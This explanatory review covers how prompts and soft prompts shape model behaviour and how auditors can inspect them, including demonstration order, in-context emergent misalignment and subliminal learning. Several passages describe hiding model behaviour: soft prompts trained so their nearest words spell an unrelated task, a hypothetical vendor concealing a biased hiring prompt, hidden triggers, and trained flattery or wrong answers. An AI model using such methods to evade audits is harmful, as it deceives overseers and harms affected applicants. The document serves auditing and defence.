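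The correction does not remove the effect of order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations and found that some gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. After the correction, accuracy was much higher but still varied widely. The good orders had no feature in common that a checker could look for. One order gave 88.7% with GPT-2 XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2, so testing an order on one model is a poor way to predict its accuracy on another.

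The order of demonstrations still affects recent models, though less than it did earlier ones. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on GPT-5-nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points from using different examples. At that spread, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about six points apart. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. These prompts held 8 to 28 demonstrations, so they are not directly comparable with the four-example prompts of 2021.

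Li, Wang and colleagues could find a good order for the demonstrations by testing candidates on about 250 labelled items. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But an order that worked well for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another, so each task needs its own search.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right label unchanged, but changed the odds between the labels by a factor of more than 2.7 in half the prompts. Some attention heads favour the latest examples, and other parts of the model counteract them. When the researchers disabled 24 of these counteracting parts, the model preferred whichever label came last.

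Long prompts are less sensitive to the order of their examples on classification tasks, but not on reasoning problems. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that accuracy on reasoning problems still varied across five random orders of the same examples. A checker should therefore test a long reasoning prompt in the exact order it will be used before approving it.

### Effects outside the task

Some demonstrations change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) showed that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. They gave Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models prompts containing narrow harmful examples, then asked harmless, unrelated questions. With 16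 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible. Instructing the models to put safety first reduced the effect.

A checker could spot harmful examples like these, but might expect them to affect only questions on the same subject. The way the prompt presents them also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a Gemini model the same harmful answers either as demonstrations or as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned answers to other questions was below 1% with documents and at least 30 percentage points higher with demonstrations. Several other leading models showed no such difference. The checker therefore needs to read the whole prompt, including its headings and instructions, and test it on the model that will use it.

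Harmless examples may have wider effects too. Fine-tuning a model on facts about an unnamed historical figure can lead it to adopt that person's views on unrelated subjects. The LessWrong post *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in the prompt can do this without fine-tuning, although the effect did not appear with three of the original datasets. Each fact is harmless on its own, so a checker would have to notice that they all describe the same person.

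### Traits hidden in training data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found an effect that a checker can't predict by reading the data. They told a model to love owls, had it produce lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and filtered out anything that didn't fit a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, and its preference for owls rose substantially. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour, even after they removed numbers with bad associations such as 666.

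The researchers couldn't find the trait by reading the data, and neither could language models prompted to look for it. Putting the examples in a model's prompt, without training on them, didn't reliably reveal the trait either. This is somewhat reassuring about demonstrations, because this kind of hidden influence seems to depend on training. The numbers also had no reliable effect on student models built from a different base model, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one model rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

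Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears with full fine-tuning and depends heavily on LoRA's settings. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that it needs neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. That study steered the first model directly instead of giving it a written instruction, which produced a stronger signal and may explain the difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is typically absent under full fine-tuning, but strong when LoRA or a penalty limits how much the model can change.

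The dispute matters for soft prompts because they are also trained and have far fewer adjustable numbers than the model. It is unclear whether a soft prompt trained on such data would pick up the trait. If it did, a checker who read every training example could still miss the trait.

A checker may be able to put some hidden traits into words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction under which a model's preferences match the data as closely as possible. The researchers tested it on pairs of better and worse answers, selected so that training on them would make a model flatter its users or behave badly. SALVE found instructions that revealed these traits, while on randomly chosen pairs it almost always returned generic ones. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs affected models of different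 kinds, so using a different base model would not have protected a developer.

### How long the reading takes

At an assumed speed of 250 words a minute, a checker can read five fixed demonstrations of 100 words each in two minutes. A many-shot prompt with 500 such demonstrations has 50,000 words and takes three hours and twenty minutes to read. A careful checker would also need time to decide whether each label is right.

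Retrieved demonstrations take much longer to check, because each input gets a different prompt and any example in the pool could appear in one. Sun and colleagues had a pool of 7,000 examples for Spider, which would take almost 47 hours to read if each were 100 words long.

A checker can save time by reading a random sample. If they read 300 examples in two hours and find no faults, probably fewer than 1% of the examples in the pool are faulty. But a pool of 7,000 could still contain up to 70 faulty examples, and the program might retrieve one of them often.

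A checker who reads the whole pool still can't tell how the examples will work together. Three demonstrations from a pool of 7,000 can form about 343 billion different prompts, counting different orders separately. Most will never occur, because the program picks examples that resemble the input. But similar examples often have the same label, so a prompt could contain only Business items even if the pool is balanced. A program can flag such prompts before they reach the model. It can also record which demonstrations went with each answer, so a checker can read the ones used for a wrong answer.

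## How can someone check a soft prompt they have been given?

A soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens for Llama 3.1 8B is a file of 81,920 numbers, with no words for a checker to read. The checker can look up the words closest to its vectors, have a model describe it, or run it on test inputs. The lookup takes almost no compute but is easy to fool, since a soft prompt can do one task while its nearest words spell out the instructions for another. Models' descriptions often name the right task but leave out much of what training added. Only the tests measure what the soft prompt does, and their results hold only for similar inputs.

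All of these checks require the frozen model that the supplier trained the soft prompt for. Comparing the file with a trusted soft prompt for the same task would not help much, because training from different random numbers produces different vectors.

### Looking up the nearest words

A virtual token has as many numbers as an ordinary embedding, so a program can compare it with every row of the embedding table and return the closest word. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

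cos(p, e) = (p · e) / (|p| |e|)

Here p is the virtual token, e is a word's embedding, p · e is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |p| and |e| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For 20 virtual tokens and the 128,000 entries in Llama 3's table, the lookup takes about 21 billion operations, slightly more than the model uses to process one token of text.

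Lester and colleagues tried this on their T5 soft prompts in 2021, with partial success. The five words nearest to a virtual token were often close in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while those nearest to a random vector were not. When a virtual token started as a label's embedding, that label was often still among its nearest words after training, though this may only mean that training had not moved the vector far. Labels also turned up when the soft prompt started from random numbers, which is more telling. For BoolQ, the nearest words often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science.

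A checker could get some idea of a task's labels and subject by looking up the words nearest to each virtual token. But the words made little sense when read in order, and in long soft prompts several virtual tokens had the same nearest words. Someone who found "science" and "technology" could not tell from these words that the task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Other soft prompts are even harder to interpret from their nearest words. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists the nearest words for one that makes a model's answers concise. They are "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". All four have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the soft prompt, so they are almost at right angles to it.

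A high similarity doesn't make the nearest entry informative either. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a small experiment with four soft prompts, each made of ten virtual tokens and trained on a different arithmetic task. All 40 virtual tokens had the same nearest entry, a rare musical symbol, with a similarity of about 0.8. Some of the tasks were addition and others multiplication, so the symbol couldn't be used to tell what each soft prompt did.

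Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*. They found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may mislead. The program always returns the nearest word, even if that word is far away. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a soft prompt close to a word, whereas training for readability does.

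To test whether the nearest words matter, a checker can replace the vectors with those words and measure performance again. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this loses all of the soft prompt's gain. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple group had somewhat better results with soft prompts of one to three virtual tokens for finding objects in images. On six of eight datasets, the nearest words kept about a third of the gain, although two of the six improvements were small enough to be noise. On the other two, the words did worse than no soft prompt, so the share kept across all eight was about a quarter.

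### Nearest words that spell out the wrong task

The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can mislead even when they form a clear instruction. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to a text about something else.

Suppose the task is to sort news by topic. The researchers pick an unrelated text, such as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts, and start the soft prompt from that text's embeddings. Ordinary training would then move the vectors to wherever they work best for news. To keep them near the text, the researchers add a penalty to the loss:

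L′(P) = L(P) + γ ‖P − E(t)‖² / m

L(P) is the ordinary loss on labelled news items, E(t) is the stack of embeddings for the unrelated text t, and m is the number of virtual tokens. The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. With γ = 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large γ, the soft prompt would be just the unrelated instruction and would sort news badly. Setting γ to 0.01 worked well for every task and text.

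After 2,000 training steps, the researchers looked up the nearest words and measured how many matched the unrelated text. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary soft prompt of the same length from the same starting point. They did this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) for five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table gives averages in per cent.

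| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, held near an unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two grades of sentiment) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (five grades) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (what kind of answer a question needs) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

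An overlap of 94% usually means one word is wrong. In one case, the nearest words exactly reproduced the instruction about two facts, and the soft prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy. In another, the nearest words formed a line of computer code, while the soft prompt graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt.

The wrong words sometimes revealed the task. One news prompt had "Category" in the middle of the instruction, and several film prompts contained "terrible", the name of one of the five grades. But a supplier who wanted to hide the task could increase the overlap by raising γ a little. On SST-2 and AG News, the overlap could approach 100% with less than a 1% loss in accuracy.

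Soft prompts are easier to disguise in larger models. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Very short soft prompts were harder to disguise. Less than 60% of the words matched with four virtual tokens, while nearly all matched with 14 or more.

Khashabi and colleagues also kept soft prompts close to a correct description of the task each was trained for. These prompts lost an average of 1.6% in accuracy, about the same as the 1.4% lost by prompts kept close to irrelevant text. Closeness to a correct description didn't improve the prompts' accuracy, so someone checking a soft prompt can't use it as evidence.

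Their explanation is that each word is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space. Infinitely many soft prompts therefore have the same nearest words, and later layers can turn small differences between these prompts into quite different outputs. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models that work with images. For *Wayward Concepts In Multimodal Models*, they trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, and a tiny change to a word's embedding could make it stand for an arbitrary concept.

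Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a supplier exploits this. A company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants but marks down a minority group. It shows customers the words nearest to the prompt, which describe a fair ranking by qualifications. The customers test the prompt on a few applicants, none of them from that group, and don't notice the bias. The experiments used only GPT-2 models, but the method requires adding just one term to the loss.

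Replacing the vectors with the embeddings of their nearest words should expose this trick. If the exact embeddings of the two-facts instruction don't sort news, that instruction was not what made the soft prompt work, though the checker still won't know what did.

### Asking the model for a description

Asking the frozen model to explain a soft prompt gives poor results, even though the model can use it. In the arithmetic experiment by the Carnegie Mellon and Apple group, the soft prompts got a 2-billion-parameter model to add or multiply the numbers in a list without any written instruction. When the researchers asked the model to explain the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts.

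The model described the task much better when the vectors came before a list of numbers, as they had in training. Given the vectors followed by 53 and 93, it correctly described the task as finding their sum. But a soft prompt that works well can still get a wrong description. The one for adding one-digit numbers got 96% of its sums right, yet the model most often described its task as continuing a sequence.

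InSPEcT, a method from Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, copies the soft prompt's internal activations into a second prompt:

1. The checker runs the frozen model on the soft prompt and records the vector at each virtual token's position in one chosen layer.
2. The checker writes a second prompt that describes a few other tasks with their labels and ends in a row of x's, one for each virtual token.
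3. While the model processes the second prompt, a program overwrites the vectors at the x's with the recorded ones, in another chosen layer.
4. The model continues the text.

For seven virtual tokens, the second prompt could look like this:

```
Name the emotion in a message: joy, anger, fear | Sort an email: spam, not spam | x x x x x x x
```

If the model treats the copied vectors as one more task description, it continues in the same format. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative" from a soft prompt trained on film reviews, which correctly describes the task.

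Ramati and colleagues trained 12 soft prompts for each of the five tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used. They measured how many of the task's labels each description contained and how many words it shared with correct descriptions (ROUGE-1). The best descriptions contained every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. They left TREC out of the results because both its soft prompts and its descriptions were poor.

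Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4. Their ratings generally rose with ROUGE-1, but of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 or more, half got a 2 and only four got a 4.

Descriptions generally improved as a soft prompt became more accurate during training, and longer soft prompts had better descriptions than shorter ones. Ramati and colleagues suggest that a short soft prompt packs too many features into each vector. A checker who gets a muddled description therefore can't be sure whether the soft prompt is weak, the soft prompt is too short, or they chose the wrong layers.

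Llama 3.1 8B offers 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of layers, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of them produce nonsense. Trying them all takes about 25 minutes per task on an A100. The researchers picked the best combination by comparing each output with the correct description, which someone checking an unknown soft prompt doesn't have. A checker who instead picks the most sensible of the 1,024 outputs may just be picking the one that agrees with the supplier's claim about the prompt.

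### Faults that descriptions have revealed

InSPEcT can still reveal problems. On SST-5, soft prompts reached only 50% to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often listed "good", "bad" and "neutral" but not "great" or "terrible". The model made matching errors, labeling 39.8% of the "great" reviews "good" and 50.1% of the "terrible" ones "bad".

Ramati and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some words, such as negations, occur more often with one label than with the others, so a model can guess the label from them without understanding the sentences. They trained ten soft prompts and used a second prompt to ask which features the task uses for each label. Words known to give away the label became more common in the answers early in training, while other words did not.

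When one of these giveaway words appeared in a description, the model also tended to overuse the matching label on inputs that contained the word. On average, it showed no such bias when the word was absent from the description. This is good evidence that a description can reveal more than the name of the task. But the researchers had a list of words to look for, and they found the pattern across many descriptions. They say that no single description is fully faithful.

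As a control, they replaced the second prompt's example tasks with nothing or with meaningless Latin. Many descriptions had messier text but still contained the right labels, so the labels were not coming from the examples.

The descriptions were unreliable as prompts. With soft prompts, accuracy was 95% on AG News, 90% on SST-2 and 96% on Subj. When descriptions that Ramati and colleagues considered accurate replaced the soft prompts, accuracy fell to 8.4%, 75% and 62%. Random guessing would get 25% on AG News, so the low score there is probably due to the description's format. It only listed topics and didn't tell the model to choose one.

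### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to turn soft prompts into text. They used LoRA to adapt a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had trained the soft prompts for. The adapted copy takes a soft prompt's 20 virtual tokens as input and writes a description.

Such a translator has to learn from many soft prompts whose tasks are known, so the researchers built two collections of tasks. One has 5,500 invented classification tasks, each with five related labels, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula. A larger language model wrote 100 sentences for each label, 2.75 million in all. The other has 635 tasks from the public dataset Super-NaturalInstructions, including summarisation, translation and question writing, with 500 input-output pairs each. The researchers used 539 of these for training and 96 for testing.

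The researchers trained a soft prompt for every task and a separate translator for each collection of tasks. The classification translator learned to list a task's five labels. The general translator learned to write out a task's instructions, and the researchers added ten paraphrases of each set of instructions to its training data.

The table compares the classification translator with InSPEcT. Recall is the share of the true labels that appear in the description, and F1 also penalises words that don't belong there.

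| Task | Translator, recall | Translator, F1 | InSPEcT, recall | InSPEcT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Invented tasks held out for testing | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

For AG News, the translator listed the four topics and then "contracts", "agreements", "deals", "real", "estate" and "area". The list includes every true label, so recall is 1, but only four of its ten words are correct, so precision is 0.4 and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57. A checker who doesn't already know the task can't tell which four words are correct.

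The translator depended less than InSPEcT on how well the soft prompt worked. One soft prompt distinguished pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow with only 41% accuracy, but the translator still listed all five. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a soft prompt may contain the right instructions but the 8-billion-parameter model can't carry them out.

InSPEcT scored zero on the invented tasks partly because computing time was limited. Searching for the best layers on the whole collection would have taken about 95 days on one A100, so the researchers used only 50 tasks. They also used 50 tasks from the general collection, where they estimated that the full search would take about nine days (539 tasks at 25 minutes each), compared with about three for the translator, including the time to train its soft prompts.

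These totals are for hundreds of soft prompts. For a single soft prompt, InSPEcT's search takes 25 minutes, and about 170 such searches would take three days. The researchers have released their translators, so someone checking a suitable soft prompt for the same Llama model could skip the training. A soft prompt for a different model would probably need a new translator.

### How much of the soft prompt a description keeps

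To test whether the general translator's descriptions were more than plausible text, Kongsomjit and colleagues gave the model these descriptions in place of the soft prompts on the 96 test tasks and scored its answers with ROUGE-L. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22, roughly 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. The translator's descriptions also worked on GPT-4o mini, a closed model.

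About 16% of the descriptions did worse than a generic prompt with no information about the task. The 32% figure is also slightly inflated, because the translator wrote several descriptions for each task and the researchers used labelled items to choose the best. With a single description per task, the score was 0.18, about 26% of the soft prompts' average.

The translator accounts for only part of the missing 68%. The tasks' written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, barely more than the translator's descriptions did on the test tasks, so even a correct description seems to lose about two thirds of what a soft prompt achieves. Some of this loss must be harmless, because a soft prompt can raise the score just by teaching the model the answer format, as in the experiments by Erkan's team.

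An auditor, however, has to know whether the missing part is harmless. Suppose a soft prompt sorts news by topic but labels every story about one company Business, even when the story belongs in another category. The description "Sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Science" would be true but would omit the rule the auditor needed to find. The 32% doesn't show whether a description lacks the answer format, some skill that is hard to put into words, or a rule like this one. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the description leaves out nothing harmful, because the test items might not mention the company.

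The translator isn't trained to find such rules, because the correct answer for every soft prompt in its training data was a description of the task, regardless of what the soft prompt had learned. A fair news prompt and a biased one would have had the same description. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns to describe what a task is and not how the soft prompt solves it. They propose building tasks from known smaller steps, so that a future translator could learn to name each step.

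It may also be hard to distinguish the different things a soft prompt has learned. Janusko and colleagues ran soft prompts without a written rubric and still could not separate knowledge of the rating task from use of the scale and the annotators' habits.

Descriptions can also be fluent but wrong. Given a soft prompt that grades film reviews from terrible to great, the general translator produced instructions for sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. These instructions were worded as clearly and confidently as its correct descriptions.

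### When the description comes from somewhere else

A model that describes vectors can draw on its own knowledge as well as on the vectors it is given. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with activations from ordinary text. They examined two methods, including Patchscopes, the framework on which InSPEcT is based. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a model given only the input text, with no activations, matched the better method on Llama 3 (64% correct) and beat it on Ministral (68% against 61%). In a further test, the describing model had knowledge that the model that produced the activations lacked, and it often used that knowledge to answer.

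A soft prompt has no input text to read back, so the result doesn't directly apply. But a translator that has identified "Sports" and "Business" might add "World" because those labels usually appear together in news datasets.

A simple control is to repeat the procedure without the soft prompt. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple group did this when they turned soft prompts for finding objects in images into written instructions. They had the model describe the objects in each training image with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into one instruction. The untuned model scored 12.5 out of 100 with these instructions, and 12.2 with instructions produced the same way but without the soft prompt. Including the soft prompt helped on ten of the 20 datasets and hurt on the other ten, so almost all of the value came from the rest of the procedure.

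More general tools are in development. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still make things up and give vague answers, and that improved training made them only marginally more capable.

The oracle's answers also come without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to estimate confidence on the task of recovering a secret word that fine-tuning had put into a model. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Someone checking a soft prompt could try the same with a list of suspected rules, but the list would have to include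 the real rule.

### Testing what it does

The most direct check is to run the model with the soft prompt and count its failures. The checker decides what counts as a failure, such as a wrong topic, and draws n test items at random from the kind of input the soft prompt will handle.

Suppose the soft prompt fails on a share p of such inputs. The probability that n independent tests all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

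(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the checker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were 1% or more, all 300 tests would pass at most about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

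The model can process 300 short news items in seconds on a modern GPU, so deciding whether each answer is right takes most of the time. At 30 seconds per item, a person needs two and a half hours for 300 items and 25 hours for 3,000.

The tests have to be independent. Thirty news items reworded ten times each don't amount to 300 tests, because a soft prompt that handles one version will probably handle the other nine.

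The limit also applies to the average failure rate over the kind of input tested, so it can hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose 2% of the job applicants that the soft prompt ranks belong to the minority group. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if the soft prompt treats all six fairly, its failure rate for that group could be as high as 39% by the exact formula. That would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, which is compatible with the 1% limit.

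To get a 1% limit for the minority group, the checker needs 300 applicants from that group, and must first suspect that the group matters. Unfair treatment may also not be visible in a single application, but a checker can look for it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

A trained prompt can also respond to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, that ordinary tests miss.

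If users can send any input, the test should include inputs outside the task. Soft prompts trained on English summaries have made a model write English when it should have used another language, and Nordby's made a chat model more willing to comply with questionable requests. The checker can run each input with and without the soft prompt. The weights are frozen, so if the program always picks the most likely next token, any difference in the output comes from the soft prompt.

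Descriptions can help a checker decide what to test. If "outside" appears in the description of an SNLI prompt, for instance, the checker can collect test items that contain the word and see whether the model overuses one label on them. Ramati and colleagues measured bias this way. If a label is correct for 65% of the items with that word and the model chooses it for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. If the checker uses a description only to choose tests, an error in it wastes time but doesn't change any test result.

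## Can steering be trained so that people can read it?

Steering can be trained to be readable to some extent. In small experiments, a model could accurately describe soft prompts that had been trained inside an ordinary sentence, and programs that search for better text prompts now produce instructions people can read. But the soft prompts it described accurately stood for very simple instructions, and in a study that tested both methods on the same images, text search did worse than soft prompts. Even a clear instruction can make a model do something its wording doesn't suggest.

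### Rewarding a prompt for being readable

One approach is to make readability part of the training goal. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* sets two requirements. The words a person reads should have the same effect as the prompt itself, which rules out looking up a soft prompt's nearest words. The words should also make sense, which the paper measures by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

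Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p is the probability GPT-2 XL assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences have lower perplexity than random lists of words because their words are easier to predict.

The researchers first tried PEZ, a method that trains a vector for each position but replaces it with the nearest word's embedding whenever it runs the model. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, T5-small got 38% right with PEZ, the same as with no prompt, and at best 62% with a soft prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so the soft prompt may have only taught the model to always answer yes. The researchers did not add perplexity to PEZ because it had already failed.

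They instead added it to RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write text prompts and rewards it for accuracy. The table shows the results for DistilGPT2, a small model, when labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

| Reward | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Sample prompt | Accuracy, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 0.78 |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 0.69 |
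| Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : | 0.50 |

Penalising high perplexity lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the prompts still gave no hint of the task. With perplexity as the only goal, the 15-token prompt became "Options" followed by "Info" again and again. Repetition is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity even when it is meaningless. The researchers concede that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. On a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in another style, the penalty lowered the content-preservation score by about 10% and made single words easier to recognise.

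Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training soft prompts for readability often lowers performance. But the combined training ran only on text prompts, so it doesn't show how readability would affect a soft prompt's performance. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes a strict trade-off in earlier work, where optimised prompts were either effective but unreadable or fluent but unrelated to the task. That description fits RLPrompt's results, but not those of newer methods in which a language model writes the prompt.

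### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a report on experiments from April 2026, keeps the same training goal but changes the soft prompt's position. An ordinary soft prompt comes before the user's message and has no grammatical role. The researchers instead trained four virtual tokens to fill the gap in a short command to Gemma 3 4B. At each training step they picked one of several frames, including "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___." and "You should ___.", so that the vectors would not depend on one wording.

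They used no labelled items. They ran the model with a written instruction such as "Be concise." and trained the soft prompt to produce the same next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, where p is the model's probability for v with the written instruction and q is its probability without it. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Paris" 80% of the time and "The" 20% of the time when given "Be concise.", but 40% and 60% of the time without it. The divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3), or about 0.33. If using the soft prompt in place of the instruction lowers the divergence to 0.01, it has closed 97% of the gap.

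For "Be concise.", an ordinary soft prompt closed 97% of the gap and a framed one closed 99%, so the frame did not hurt performance. The researchers then asked the model what each soft prompt meant. Its best answer for the ordinary one mentioned summarising an instruction "in a concise way", while others, such as "Rewrite.", did not convey the instruction. Its answers for the framed one included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise."

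The second target behavior was to answer in Spanish. When the model described the ordinary soft prompt, every description was in Spanish, because the soft prompt affected the description too. With the framed soft prompt, the model wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

The researchers examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a small number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as brevity. At layer 17, the error in rebuilding activations for the ordinary "concise" soft prompt was about 50 times the error for random tokens, which suggests that the soft prompt put the model in a state that text rarely produces. Framing brought the error back towards normal. The table shows how many of the features active for each target were also active for the soft prompts. The third target is a literary narrator.

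| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by ordinary soft prompt | Shared by framed soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answer in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary narrator | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The framed soft prompts shared more features, including ones for brevity and for Spanish. But they still lacked 93% of the features for "Be concise.", 87% of those for Spanish and 98% of those for the narrator. The frame may account for some of the overlap. One shared feature responds to command verbs, and words such as "Be" could activate it whatever the vectors contain. Testing untrained vectors in the same frames would show how much of the overlap comes from training.

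The researchers created the literary narrator without a written instruction, by adding a vector to the model's activations that turned its usual helpful style into dark, dramatic prose. They then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the gap and the framed one 66%, so here the more readable prompt was the less accurate imitation.

The descriptions of the framed soft prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and an instruction to be a dark, brooding narrator. Others mentioned "Iaeb Jagthos" and a "Bijagalese windjammer", which the model seems to have invented. A reader could tell that the soft prompt creates a dramatic character, but not which description to believe. The researchers do not report using these descriptions as prompts to test whether they produce the same style.

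Three targets on one small model are not much evidence. A companion summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), adds a fourth target, which is to give wrong answers, but includes no figures for it. "Concise" also fits naturally after "Be", while a rule such as "label every story about this company Business" does not. The experiments don't show whether a model would mention such a rule when describing a framed soft prompt that also sorts news correctly.

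### Teaching the model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on the same model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using requests that ended "Give me a ___ answer." For each of seven behaviours, they used 700 questions with three sample answers per question. Training made the sample answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely.

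Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma twelve questions about the new word, such as what kind of responses it describes. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a written instruction. To check the instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the behaviour again. The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each version closed. The last column is for the best single-word synonym Gemma offered.

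| Behaviour | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The descriptions reproduced most of the new words' effect, far more than the translator's descriptions did for ordinary soft prompts. But these behaviours were easy to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues had produced the training answers with short instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so a good description already existed.

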